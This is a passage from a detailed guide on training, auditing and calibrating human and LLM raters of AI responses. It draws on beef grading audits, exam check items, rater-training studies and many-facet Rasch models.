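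The ranking result is weak evidence against examples because the human markers' rankings had an average correlation of just 0.05 with each other, which left the models almost no shared order to learn. The models' correlation with the markers was also near zero before the models saw any examples. The study shows that examples can correct severity, but not whether they help judges rank essays whose quality people agree on.

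*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) found that a single scored example did little to improve ranking. Lail and Markham work for Composo AI, which sells evaluation tools. They used 1,753 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one correct response and three worse ones. The judge, GPT-5.4, scored every response from 1 to 10 and succeeded if the correct response alone got the highest score.

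| What the judge received | One score per response | Average of eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| With a scored good response | 72.4% | about the same |
| With a scored bad response | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| With a one-sentence criterion for the type of task | 74.7% | 83.6% |

Each figure could be off by about two points, so the difference between a good and a bad example may be due to chance. The criterion helped more than either kind of example, and it still helped when Lail and Markham averaged eight scores. An example from a different type of task did as well as a good one from the same type (72.4%), which suggests that the judge learned little about the task from the examples.

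This was a hard test for examples. The judge saw the same example with all four responses to a prompt, so any correction to its severity would cancel out in the ranking. The example's score also came from the same judge, who had scored it once, and no experts had confirmed it. The equivalent in diamond grading would be a master stone picked at random and examined once by one grader. The results are a reason not to expect better rankings from one casually chosen example, but they are little evidence about how well a carefully graded set would work for giving absolute scores.

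A wrong reference can hurt grading more than a correct one helps. Yeadon and colleagues also had the five models mark AI-written answers to 1,151 physics questions from schools and textbooks. Without a solution to compare against, the models' combined marks were off by 12.7% of the available marks. Providing the correct solution reduced the error to 8.3%, but providing a false one, with a changed sign or a misplaced factor of ten, for example, raised it to 31.6%. On five questions that each carried several marks, all five models gave zero to an answer that the human markers considered fully correct. The instructions partly explain this, since they told the models to compare the answer strictly with the solution provided. But raters get similar instructions, and one wrong reference example could mislead a whole team in the same direction.

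### Do examples help human raters?

Neither study gave reference examples to human raters, so the evidence for using them with people who judge AI responses comes mainly from industry practice. That evidence is better for grading colour and marbling than for grading helpfulness.

The physics study does suggest where examples are most needed. The human essay markers had written guidance about the course content but no scored example essays, and they barely agreed on how to rank the essays. The three people who marked scientific plots by students and AI models had only a short description of a scale from 0 to 5, which mentioned things like correct axes, units and labels. Their totals for 14 plots differed by an average of only 2.4 to 5.2 marks out of 70, depending on the pair of markers. A short definition may be enough when it mentions things anyone can see.

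A developer can cheaply test a few examples before paying for a full set. All raters score the same responses using the written instructions, and a randomly chosen half also see the examples. If the examples only correct severity, the raters who see them will have closer average scores than the other raters but will agree no better on rankings. The examples would then still be useful for absolute scores, but would do almost nothing for preference labels, where severity cancels out. The developer should include some responses with errors that experts have verified, to check whether the examples make raters agree on the wrong grade.

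### Choosing a set for AI responses

The boundaries between grades need examples first, because most disagreements happen there. For a 5-point scale, these are the weakest responses that still earn a 2, 3, 4 and 5. It also helps to have one example from the middle of each grade, because a response can earn a 4 in many ways and a borderline case doesn't show what is typical. This makes nine examples for each kind of task.

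Experts will find the borderline examples hardest to grade, so these need the most opinions. If each expert's estimate is typically off by 5 points out of 100, the average of nine independent estimates is off by about 1.7. The extra work is worthwhile because a mistake in a reference example shifts the grade of every response near the same grade boundary, rather than affecting one response as a mistake in an ordinary label does.

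Each reference response needs an explanation of its grade, because responses can differ in accuracy, length, tone and many other ways, and raters need to know which difference decided the grade. A master stone graded G doesn't need one, because master stones differ only in colour. The most useful explanations also include what would have raised or lowered the grade by one. For example, "Correct, but would need to include next steps to be a 5" is more useful than "a good answer with room for improvement".

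The examples also have to cover different kinds of response. GIA used to grade brown diamonds against yellow masters, which worked for the faintly brown stones it usually received. After a large mine opened in Australia in the 1980s, clients began to submit darker brown stones, so GIA assembled a set of brown masters. When a diamond falls between the two colours, graders compare it with both sets and use the closer match. Similarly, examples of advice to tenants won't help raters much in judging a refusal of a dangerous request or the record of an AI agent's work on a software project. When raters report that nothing in the set resembles what they are judging, the developer should add a set for that kind of response.

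Raters should be able to see the examples while they work. GIA doesn't trust its graders to remember a colour, and a rater is unlikely to remember where a document they read last month drew the line between 3 and 4. Forty or fifty examples would be too many to display at once, but after the rater picks a provisional grade, the screen could show the examples at that grade's lower and upper boundaries, much as a diamond grader narrows the choice to two masters. Showing examples only after the rater has formed a first impression may also limit the kind of contrast effect GIA found with its colour chips, in which an item's neighbours changed how it looked.

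The other viewing conditions deserve the same attention. Two raters are not judging quite the same response if one sees formatted text and the other sees raw formatting symbols, or if only one is allowed to look up facts.

Text examples don't fade, and a developer can copy them perfectly. The explanations of their grades are easier to distort, because team leaders retell them to new raters in their own words, and changes can accumulate with each retelling. New raters should therefore learn from one protected master set that records every example with its grade, reason, date and the experts who graded it. The developer should keep some examples with agreed grades hidden from raters for later use as check items.

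Examples still go out of date. A change in the law can make a correct answer about deposits false, so somebody should check the facts in the set regularly. As models improve, the best example may also come to look ordinary. Replacing it with a stronger one would raise the standard for a 5 and make this year's scores impossible to compare with last year's. Adding a grade or an example above the old one preserves the comparison. Before an example is removed, experts should grade its replacement beside it, as the cotton industry grades new boxes beside old standards.

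### When raters copy the surface

Raters can learn the wrong thing from a set of good examples. If the 5s average 400 words and the 2s average 100, a rater could grade the whole set correctly by length alone. A model trained on that rater's grades would then learn to favor length too.

Yeadon and colleagues found a small sign of this kind of error in LLM judges. When the five models were given the correct solutions, the number of wrong answers that all five awarded full marks fell from 13 to 2, but the number of correct answers that all five rejected rose from 9 to 12. The researchers suggest that the models had started to use the solution as a template and to penalise correct answers that were worded differently. The rise of three could easily be chance, though the explanation is plausible and could apply to people too.

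The best protection is to choose reference examples whose style doesn't predict their grade. Each high grade should have a short example and a long one, and at least one polished, confident response should get a low grade because it is wrong. The developer can check the set by trying to predict the grades from length, number of headings and politeness alone. If the predictions are accurate, the set needs different examples.

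Another check is to compare labels from before and after the raters received the examples. If the top-scoring responses to similar prompts have become much longer but no more accurate, the raters have probably learned to reward length.

### A sample set for helpfulness

This short set uses the tenant's earlier question about the deposit and the worn carpet.

| Grade | Reference response | Reason for the grade |
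|---|---|---|
| 5 | Usually not. Ordinary wear is the landlord's cost, though you may have to pay for damage such as burns. Ask in writing for an itemised list of damage and the return of your deposit. If the landlord refuses, you may be able to use a deposit dispute service or a small claims court. Check the deadline where you live. | Correct, and the tenant knows what to do next. |
| 5 | The same answer, followed by a short letter for the tenant to send. | The letter is useful, but the response would be a 5 without it. Length doesn't affect the grade. |
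| 4 (lower boundary) | Usually not. Landlords can charge for damage, such as burns, but not for ordinary wear. | Correct and answers the question. A next step would make it a 5. Without the rule about wear it would be a 3. |
| 3 | It depends on how the carpet came to look that way. Read your lease and find any photographs from when you moved in. | Nothing is false and the advice is sensible, but the tenant still doesn't know who pays for ordinary wear. |
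| 2 | Usually not, because ordinary wear is the landlord's cost. You don't need to do anything, since disputed deposits are always returned automatically. | The main answer is correct, but the false advice could make the tenant miss a deadline. |
| 1 | Great question! Yes, deposits exist to cover wear, so your landlord may keep all of it. Next time, you can protect yourself by putting down rugs, taking off your shoes indoors and having the carpet cleaned every year. | Wrong about the one thing the tenant asked. The friendly tone and practical tips don't make up for that. |

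The 1 is longer and friendlier than the 4, and the two 5s differ greatly in length, so raters can't rely on either feature. The 2 also settles whether a correct main answer can make up for harmful advice, which a written scale could easily leave open. Some developers might reasonably give it a 3, but they should decide that before rating begins, because otherwise each rater will decide it alone.

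A full set would also need examples at the lower boundaries of 2, 3 and 5, and similar examples for other kinds of task. Before anyone uses it, several experts should grade the responses without seeing the proposed grades. If they split evenly between 2 and 3 on the response with the false advice, the developer has to decide how much a harmful error should count and write that rule into the scale, because rewriting the example's explanation won't be enough.

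## Training, testing and auditing graders

Reference examples don't help much if graders misapply them. In the 1970s USDA had an official standard for beef, pictures of the degrees of marbling, and supervisors who travelled from plant to plant. But when the US General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, had a meat scientist regrade 2,215 carcasses in 29 plants, many of the original grades were wrong. *Department of Agriculture's Beef Grading* (Staats, 1978) reported that 474 carcasses (21%) had the wrong grade for quality, for yield (the amount of usable meat) or for both. The error rate ranged from zero at one plant to 36% at another.

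Of the 497 errors on these carcasses, 62% made the grade too high. A packer earned about $47 more for a typical carcass if the grader called it Choice when it should have been Good, which was then the next grade down.

USDA objected that the expert had more time than its graders and should have worked with a panel. The first objection matters little, since the point was to measure how accurate grades were under normal conditions. The second is fair, because one expert can be wrong. USDA's local supervisors accepted his verdict on 78% of the carcasses he called misgraded. Counting only those, the error rate was still about 17%.

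Staats blamed management for much of this. USDA had never decided how accurate a grader had to be. Trainees took tests after six months but didn't have to pass them. In two classes that finished in 1977, trainees got an average of 24% and 29% of quality grades wrong, and one trainee got 63% wrong. Nobody retested graders later against a fixed standard. A grader could make some "errors that result in embarrassment for his supervisor" and still be rated satisfactory on the appraisal form.

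Some production lines also moved too fast. Graders made errors on 24% of carcasses on lines that moved at least 300 an hour, compared with 21% on slower lines and 20% where the carcasses hung still. But only five plants had the fastest lines, and slowing them would not have prevented most of the errors. Supervisors told graders to set borderline carcasses aside for a second look, but graders hesitated, partly because plant staff might harass them and partly because the graders took pride in keeping up.

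Packers also put pressure on graders by complaining. A packer who appealed formally had to pay for the regrading if fewer than 10% of the grades were wrong, and nobody had appealed formally in five years. Packers complained informally instead, which was free. USDA's Omaha office received 25 informal complaints in six months, 24 of them about carcasses graded below Choice. In 20 of the 25 reviews, fewer than 10% of the grades were wrong. No packer complains that a grade is too high, so complaints only push graders to give higher grades.

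Generous grading seems to have continued after the reforms. Between 2005 and 2008, USDA graders rated 70% of 18,080 carcasses Choice, while cameras, which also made errors, put only 51% in that grade (Jang, Ishdorj and colleagues, 2017, *Exploring the Existence of Grader Bias in Beef Grading*).

### How USDA audits plant employees

Packing plant employees now do some of the beef grading, even though their employer profits from high grades. The first trial began in Washington state in 2012, according to USDA's *Audit-Based Beef Grading Can Mean Better Efficiency, Lower Costs* (2013). Four plant employees and one USDA grader replaced two full-time USDA graders, which halved the company's grading costs.

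The rules in force since 26 May 2026 supply most of what was missing in 1978. To qualify, a plant employee must score at least 70% on a written exam and 80% on a practical test, which compares the candidate's grades with those of experts. USDA tests certified employees every month and makes them renew their certification every two years. Carcasses must also rest for at least ten minutes between cutting and grading so that the marbling has time to show, whereas in 1978 some graders waited only a minute and a half.

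A USDA grader checks a sample of carcasses during each shift and weights errors by size. USDA divides each degree of marbling into 100 points, and Choice begins at 400. If an employee calls a carcass Choice and the USDA grader scores it at 360, that isn't an error. A score of 350 or 340 makes it a minor error, which counts as half, and 330 or below makes it a major error, which counts in full. This is more lenient than the 1978 standard, when the expert called any carcass more than 20 points outside its grade a major error, so a plant's results today aren't comparable with the old figure of 21%.

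For a shift of 501 to 1,000 cattle, the USDA grader normally checks 80 carcasses, and the shift passes with up to 5 errors. If every error is major and errors are independent, the chance of passing at a true error rate p is:

chance of passing = sum, for k = 0 to 5, of C(80, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(80 − k)

C(80, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 80 carcasses are wrong. At an error rate of 5%, the chances of finding 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 errors are 1.7%, 7.0%, 14.5%, 19.8%, 20.0% and 16.0%, which add up to 79%. The same calculation gives the rest of this table:

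| True error rate | Normal (80 checked, up to 5 errors) | Tightened (80 checked, up to 3 errors) | Reduced (50 checked, up to 3 errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99% | 92% | 98% |
| 5% | 79% | 43% | 76% |
| 10% | 18% | 4% | 25% |

One shift's audit is a weak test, since a plant that gets 10% of its grades wrong still passes almost one time in five. The rules for switching between levels of checking make the system much stricter. After a failed shift, the plant moves to tightened checking for three days. If it fails again during those days, USDA graders take over for a week and the plant pays their travel costs. A plant with a 5% error rate has an 8% chance of passing all three tightened days, compared with 79% for a plant with a 2% error rate.

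USDA checks fewer carcasses at plants with good records. After a plant passes 20 times in a row at the normal level, USDA checks only 50 carcasses per shift until the plant fails. A plant with a 2% error rate has a 90% chance of 20 straight passes, while a plant with a 5% error rate has less than a 1% chance. The rule therefore saves USDA work with little risk of relaxing checks at careless plants.

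### Check items in exam marking

Beef auditors review grades after the grader has assigned them. Exam boards can also test markers while they work, using hidden pre-marked answers called check items. Rhead and colleagues used these items to estimate how often students get the right grade.

Before they start real marking, markers of England's national tests for the last year of primary school must pass a test of five to eight pre-marked answers for each question, according to the Standards and Testing Agency's *Test development handbook 2023* (2023). They mark a few more pre-marked answers at the start of every session, and hidden check items appear throughout. WJEC, the Welsh exam board, uses eight check items per question, according to its *Marking of examination scripts*.

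Exam boards allow for reasonable disagreement. Ofqual's *Exam marking* (2018) gives the example of an 8-mark question with a tolerance of one mark either way. If the senior examiners gave an answer 6, a marker may give it 5, 6 or 7. A marker who falls outside the tolerance has to stop marking that question for the time being, but may be able to continue with others. Ofqual says the board may retrain the marker and correct earlier marks. According to Tes, a marker who fails too often may have to give up the question permanently, and the board re-marks the work.

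Re-marking matters because check items catch problems late. In the primary school tests, about one answer in 40 is a check item. If a marker starts getting 20% of answers wrong, they will mark 200 answers on average before failing a check item. With one check item in 20, the average is still 100.

Primary school markers matched the senior markers on 99.3% of check items in 2025, according to Ofqual's *National assessments regulation annual report 2025*. Much of this agreement is probably due to easy questions, some of which need no professional judgement to mark. English literature examiners, who work under similar checks, give exactly the definitive mark about half the time.

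### How much an entry test predicts

*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, a 2022 study, followed 1,329 graders who scored short written answers from American schools on a scale from 0 to 2. To pass the entry test, a grader had to match the expert score on at least seven of the ten answers in one of two sets. A score two points away from the expert's failed the whole set. Once qualified, the graders gave 644,670 scores on check items, which made up 5% of their work.

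Graders who did better on the entry test were slightly more accurate later. Those who made a two-point error on the test were later off by an extra 0.02 points per answer, compared with an average error of about 0.16. Experience, education and a current teaching job made no difference. This is a good reason to select graders by testing them on the task instead of by their CVs.

The study probably understates the value of the test, because people who failed never graded real answers. But the test was too short to be very selective. A grader who matches the experts only 60% of the time has a 38% chance of getting at least seven out of ten right, and a 62% chance of doing so at least once in two attempts (ignoring the rule on two-point errors). If the test were a single set of 40 answers with the same 70% pass mark, that grader would pass only 13% of the time, while a grader with 80% accuracy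 would still pass 96% of the time.

Differences between graders explained 3% of the variation in accuracy on check items, while differences between the answers explained 22%. When several good graders fail the same check item, it is worth reviewing the item before reviewing the graders. Exam boards do withdraw check items, and Ofqual's *Quality of marking* tells them to exclude those items from their accuracy data.

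### What training can improve

Frame-of-reference training is the best-supported method of training people to rate others' performance. It teaches everyone the same idea of what each grade means. The trainer describes typical behaviour at each level of the scale. Participants then grade a practice case, such as a video of a manager talking to an employee, and compare their grades. Afterwards, the trainer explains which grade the case should get for each quality and why. In experiments, the training often takes under an hour.

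In *Rater training revisited*, Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) combined the results of more than four times as many studies as a 1994 review and confirmed that the method improves accuracy. It helped raters most with ranking people correctly on each quality and with observing accurately. The ranking result is encouraging for preference labels, which depend on getting the order right.

Researchers usually report such gains as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the trained and untrained groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within a group. The 1994 review also covered a related method, observation training, which teaches people to observe closely and take notes. According to *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, the review found a d of 0.77 for the accuracy of ratings and 0.49 for the accuracy of observations. A d of 0.77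 means that the average trained person is more accurate than about 78% of untrained people. Few studies had tested observation training, however, so these figures are uncertain.

Results in medicine are mixed:

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument* | Raters of doctors' teaching, before and after training | Intraclass correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.64 |
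| Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity* | 47 surgeons, randomly given frame-of-reference training or none | No significant effect on ratings of stitching and knot-tying |
| *Rater Training in Medical Education* | 44 surgeons, randomly given longer or shorter frame-of-reference training | 88% accuracy against 80%, not a significant difference |

The raters in the first study began with almost no agreement, so they had a lot of room to improve, and some of the gain may have come from practice. The two surgical studies were too small to rule out a useful effect. Training may also add less when people already know what good work looks like, as surgeons presumably do with a knot.

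Practice and feedback may improve graders' accuracy more than explaining the standard does. *Rater training* compared the parts of frame-of-reference training with a control group. Repeated practice made ratings more accurate, and feedback on the practice ratings increased the gain. Lessons on the standard increased agreement among raters but did not make them more accurate than the control group, so a developer who measured only agreement would have wrongly concluded that the lessons worked.

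### Entry tests and checks for AI raters

Much less is public about how developers test their raters. In the typical contract that Lambert describes, the early batches serve as the test, which is a slow and expensive way to discover that a rater has misunderstood the instructions. Lambert adds that developers who can't quickly feed new labels into their training system are also slow to tell the firm supplying them what to improve.

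Recent studies show why a developer should test raters on the judgement it needs. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's 2025 study often disagreed despite an hour of training, about as long as a frame-of-reference training session. An hour of practice on pairs with agreed answers, each followed by an explanation, might have worked better, though nobody tried it on these students.

Attention checks are useful but test very little. Raters in Qiu and colleagues' 2026 study passed nearly all of their checks but still agreed poorly on whether ordinary pairs had similar meanings.

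Dismissing raters can also change the majority verdicts, as Ghafouri and colleagues found when they removed the least consistent raters from a dataset on harmful prompts. The new verdicts may well be better, but the developer should examine them first. Blind repeats can identify inconsistent raters without anyone deciding which answer is right, while check items require someone to choose the right answer.

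### When raters learn to match the checker

The beef audit found a case of graders following their local supervisors' standards. One regional office required about a fifth of a degree less marbling for Choice than another did. Each office's own supervisors checked its graders, so a grader could satisfy the supervisor and still be too generous by another office's standard. National supervisors visited the six audited offices 36 times in a year but didn't report this difference.

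The danger is greater with AI responses because tastes differ. Suppose 60% of users and raters like short answers, 40% like long ones, and every rater follows their own taste 90% of the time. Half of the check items test facts, which all raters get right 90% of the time. The other half are pairs of equally correct answers, and the person who wrote the items, who likes short answers, has marked the shorter one as better. Raters who like short answers will score 90% overall, while those who like long answers will score 50%. If the pass mark is 70%, most raters who like long answers will have to leave or learn to choose short ones.

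On pairs that differ only in length, two randomly chosen raters from the original team would agree 51% of the time. After the check items are applied, agreement rises to 82%. This makes the labels look far better, but a reward model trained on them will learn that nearly everyone likes short answers.

Check items should therefore have answers that the developer can prove. For the tenant with the worn carpet, one response might correctly say that the landlord must pay for ordinary wear, while the other says that the tenant must. A developer can easily make such a pair by taking a good response and adding one verified error, such as a false deadline or a failure to follow an instruction. As with reference examples, style shouldn't give the answer away, so the flawed response should be the longer, friendlier or better formatted one about half the time.

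Some errors are easy for the checker to miss too. Lambert notes that flattery and similar biases often fall outside the criteria developers think of giving to raters, so some check items should include one response that politely agrees with a user's mistake and one that corrects it.

Several experts should judge each item separately, and the developer should keep only the items they all agree on. If experts split 60 to 40 on matters of taste, three will agree on 28% of such items by chance, but five will agree on only 9%. This works only if the experts have different tastes. Five colleagues who wrote the instructions together would approve each other's preferences.

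Items that every expert agrees on are usually easier than ordinary work, so raters' accuracy on them will overstate their accuracy on other items. The developer can add harder pairs that have no right answer, leave them out of the raters' scores, and repeat them without telling the raters to see how stable each rater's choices are.

Feedback needs the same care. A rater who chose the response with the false deadline should see the correct deadline and its source. A rater who disagrees with the checker about tone should get no feedback, unless the instructions contain a rule about tone. Raters should also be able to dispute a check item in writing, and the item should not affect their score while an expert reviews it. Unlike the packers, they have reason to complain about errors in either direction, because any wrong reference answer can count against them.

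### An audit table for forty raters

Suppose a developer employs 40 full-time raters. At three and a half minutes per pair, each judges about 600 pairs in a 35-hour week. If 5% of the pairs are check items, as in exam marking, each rater sees 30 a week, and the team produces 1,200 checked labels out of 24,000.

Copying USDA's limits would be a mistake because choosing between two long responses is harder than reading marbling with the help of a camera. A rater who gets 10% of check items wrong may be acceptable, but would pass USDA's normal check of 80 items only 18% of the time. The table below gives limits meant to keep raters who are wrong 10% of the time and catch those who are wrong 25% of the time. A developer should replace these two rates with its own after testing some raters it trusts.

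| Level of checking | Check items per week | Errors allowed | Chance of passing if wrong 10% of the time | Chance of passing if wrong 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced | 15 | 3 | 94% | 46% |
| Normal | 30 | 5 | 93% | 20% |
| Tightened | 60 | 9 | 93% | 5% |

Tightened checking here doubles the number of items, whereas USDA keeps the sample size the same and allows fewer errors. With only 30 items, lowering the limit from 5 errors to 3 would catch nearly all of the weak raters but also fail 35% of the good ones.

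New raters start at the normal level after passing an entry test of about 40 items. A rater who fails one week gets 60 check items the next. The developer keeps both weeks' labels out of training until the result is in, because their effect is hard to remove from a model once it has trained on them. A rater who fails again stops work, practises with feedback and retakes the entry test on new items, while other raters redo the doubtful labels.

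A rater who passes four times in a row at the normal level moves to reduced checking. A rater who is wrong 10% of the time has a 74% chance of passing all four, and one who is wrong 25% of the time has about a 0.2% chance. A rater who fails once at the reduced level returns to normal checking.

Even if all 40 raters are good, about three will fail the normal-level test each week by chance. Most will pass the larger follow-up test, but the developer will still wrongly stop a good rater about once every five weeks. A single bad week should therefore never affect anyone's pay.

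Errors can have different weights, as in beef grading. Calling the wrong response "slightly better" could count as half an error, and calling it "much better" as a full one. The limits in the table are based on counting every error in full, so a developer who uses half errors would need to recalculate them.

A six-week contract needs at least 180 different check items per rater, or about 300 in total to allow for tightened checking and withdrawn items. If five experts each spend three and a half minutes on every item, they will need about 88 hours in total, plus time for the items they reject. The developer should write the items itself and withhold the answers from the labelling firm, which benefits when its raters pass. It should also replace the items regularly, because raters on the same team talk to each other.

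Raters need enough time. If a firm pays by the label, slowing down over a difficult pair costs the rater money, much as a meat grader could get in trouble with the plant for setting a carcass aside. Giving raters a button that sends a pair to an expert, and paying them the same for using it as for a label, would remove that penalty. The developer can limit abuse by checking how often each rater uses the button.

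## Correcting for strict and lenient raters and combining their grades

Raters can pass every audit and still differ in severity, because a rater who scores everything half a point low may never make an error large enough to fail. Severity cancels out when one rater compares two responses, but it distorts the scores when responses are rated separately.

Exam researchers correct for strict and lenient raters with the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989. It estimates the quality of the items and the severity of the raters together. A simpler correction is to adjust each rater's scores by the difference between their average and the team's, but this goes wrong if one rater happened to get worse responses than the others.

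### The many-facet Rasch model

The model predicts how likely a rater is to give the higher of two adjacent grades:

ln(chance of grade k / chance of grade k − 1) = quality of the response − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for grade k

Criteria on which responses rarely score well have a higher difficulty. The threshold for grade k is the quality at which a response is as likely to get grade k as the grade below it, given an average rater and an average criterion. All four terms are in log-odds, like the scores in the Bradley-Terry model.

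Suppose a lenient rater (severity −0.5) and a strict rater (severity 1.0) both score the short answer about the worn carpet for helpfulness. The answer has a quality of 1.0 and the criterion a difficulty of 0. The thresholds for grades 2, 3, 4 and 5 are −2.0, −0.7, 0.7 and 2.0. For a 4 rather than a 3, the log-odds are:

- lenient rater: 1.0 − 0 − (−0.5) − 0.7 = 0.8, or odds of 2.2 to 1 in favour of the 4
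- strict rater: 1.0 − 0 − 1.0 − 0.7 = −0.7, or odds of 2 to 1 against it

The same calculation for the other grades gives the chance of each:

| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | under 1% | 2% | 21% | 47% | 29% | 4.0 |
| Strict | 3% | 23% | 47% | 23% | 3% | 3.0 |

The model therefore predicts that the same response will get a 3 from the strict rater and a 4 from the lenient one. A rater of average severity would give it 3.7 on average, which the developer can use as the corrected score.

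Nobody knows the raters' severities or the responses' qualities in advance, so software has to estimate them. It searches for values that make the predicted total of grades for each rater and each response equal the actual total. The Bradley-Terry method similarly matches predicted and actual totals of wins.

The correction removes only steady differences between raters. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted the model to eight people's scores for 1,600 news summaries. After the correction for severity, scores still typically differed from the model's predictions by about 0.9 points on a 5-point scale. The choice of raters seems to have mattered more. Quality estimates from all eight people had a rank correlation of 0.41 with those from seven of the larger LLM judges, but using only the three experts raised the correlation to 0.69.

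The basic model also assumes that all raters are equally consistent and that their severity stays the same across items. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes versions that relax these assumptions. Raters can also place the thresholds between scores differently. One rater may avoid 1s and 5s while another uses little else, a difference that a single severity figure can't describe. *VetScore* (2026) therefore estimates separate thresholds for each person who scored the potential harm of claims in veterinary answers, and these thresholds differed substantially.

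### Linking raters through shared responses

The model can separate severity from quality only if the sets of responses that raters score overlap. Suppose one team scores 500 responses and averages 4.0, while another team scores 500 different responses and averages 3.5. The second team may be half a point stricter, its responses may be half a point worse, or some of each. *Subset connectedness*, from Winsteps, which publishes the widely used Rasch program Facets, warns that infinitely many solutions fit such data equally well. Facets still prints one of them, so a developer who ignores the warning will get precise-looking scores that are comparable only within each team.

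Raters don't all have to score everything. *Judging Plans and Facets* describes essays from the Advanced Placement exams, which American students take for university credit. A plan that let researchers compare every judge directly with every other took 1,152 ratings. A sparser plan connected all the judges, students and questions with 180 ratings, though with less precision. Two judges didn't need to score the same essay if each scored one that a third judge also scored.

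The links between raters can break without anyone noticing. Exam boards often have raters work in pairs and change partners, but *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* notes that unsupervised raters may keep the same partner throughout. It recommends starting the analysis as soon as the first ratings arrive, because once rating is over, the only remedy is to make an assumption about the disconnected groups of raters, such as that they were equally strict on average.

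The simplest safeguard is a set of items that everyone scores. In *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, all raters of a spoken English test scored six benchmark tapes along with their normal work, and smaller sets of these tapes were also enough to put all the raters on one scale. DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, also recommend a common set if most items get only one rating, though using two raters per item gave more precise results.

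Six tapes can be enough to link raters but are too few to measure their severity well. Winsteps' *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs* recommends at least 30 ratings for each rater and 10 uses of each grade. In the carpet example, 30 scores would give the strict rater's average to within about 0.15 points, while six would give it only to within about 0.35. A developer who already gives each rater 30 check items a week can use them to link the raters, if everyone gets the same items and scores them on the ordinary scale.

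Random assignment is a useful backup. If software assigns responses at random and each rater scores several hundred, the raters' batches will be about equally good, so large differences in average score will mostly reflect how strict each rater is. This doesn't work if some raters get only medical questions or choose their own work.

### Agreement on a scale whose grades are out of order

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used the model to compare people with language models as raters of hate speech. They started with 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had already rated. Each person answered ten questions about a comment, ranging from whether it was respectful to whether it called for mass killing. Nine questions had five possible answers and one had three.

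Nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then answered the same questions about two smaller sets: 5,990 comments, and 70 comments that had each received more than 200 human ratings.

To estimate the models' severity, Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the hatefulness of the 70 comments and the difficulty of the questions at the values from the human ratings. Only the models' severities and the thresholds could then vary, so the comments linked the models to the human scale. All nine models called comments hateful more readily than the median person did. (In this study a "severe" rater is one who needs more convincing before calling something hateful.)

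To estimate the thresholds, they fitted the model to the language models' answers about the 5,990 comments, without the human values. On a working scale, each threshold is higher than the one before, because "strongly agree" should require more of the measured quality than "agree". Four questions met this condition, including those on sentiment and respect. The questions on insults and on status each had one threshold out of order. The thresholds for the questions on dehumanising language, violence and genocide followed no overall order. Yet the language models agreed well with one another about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758.

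An example shows how both can be true. Suppose a question has the answers "no", "unclear" and "yes", and the thresholds are 0.5 for "unclear" and −0.5 for "yes". Even for a comment in the middle, a rater picks "unclear" only 23% of the time, and picks "no" and "yes" 38% of the time each. As comments become more violent, the most likely answer goes directly from "no" to "yes". If most comments are plainly violent or plainly harmless, raters will still agree on nearly all of them.

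Thresholds in the wrong order therefore mean that some grade is never the most likely choice, so the scale has fewer working grades than it seems to. They don't mean that "agree" indicates less violence than "neither agree nor disagree". The usual remedy is to merge the grade that is never most likely with a neighbouring one. Answers in the hate speech collection's human ratings had already been merged this way, reducing the genocide question from five answers to two.

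The 0.758 agreement figure comes from the 70 comments and the thresholds come from the 5,990, so the contrast between agreement and order is slightly looser than it looks. The general point doesn't depend on that figure, and developers who report only agreement would still miss the problem.

Other results suggest that severity shouldn't be treated as a fixed number. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, GPT-OSS 120B's odds of giving the more hateful of two adjacent answers fell by nearly half. MiniMax M2.5's severity changed from −0.40 to −1.03 when it got the questions one at a time. Severity also varied with the question, which subtracting one number per rater can't correct. About 88% of people and of models considered one comment about disabled people violent, but 75% of people and only 11% of models considered it genocidal.

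### How much another rater helps

Averaging several raters reduces random errors, which the Rasch correction leaves alone. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of k raters from the reliability r of one:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

| One rater | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
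| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Each additional rater improves reliability by less than the one before. The four Australian wine critics had an individual reliability of 0.426. The formula gives 0.748 for their average, which matches the figure the researchers reported.

The formula can be rearranged to give the number of raters needed to reach a target reliability. For a reliability of 0.75, it is 3 × (1 − r) / r, rounded up. *PainterBench* (2026) uses this rule to set how many people should rate each AI model's drawing, and gets 12 for creativity and 8 for how recognisable the drawing is. Higher targets can require many more raters. In *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of meaning, a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item out of context and 25 to 29 in context.

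The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent. If all the raters mistake length for quality, adding more of them will make the average more consistent but won't remove that error.

Using more raters per response also means grading fewer responses for the same money. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), one human rater needed four essay prompts per type of task to reach the target reliability, and two raters needed two prompts. Both plans take four ratings, so adding a second rater didn't reduce the number of ratings needed. But *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that collecting more ratings per item was an efficient way to detect differences, particularly with measures that account for the spread of opinions, which a single rating can't show.

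One label per pair is often enough for training a reward model, but test sets need several, because each of their grades matters.

### Mean, median, majority or expert

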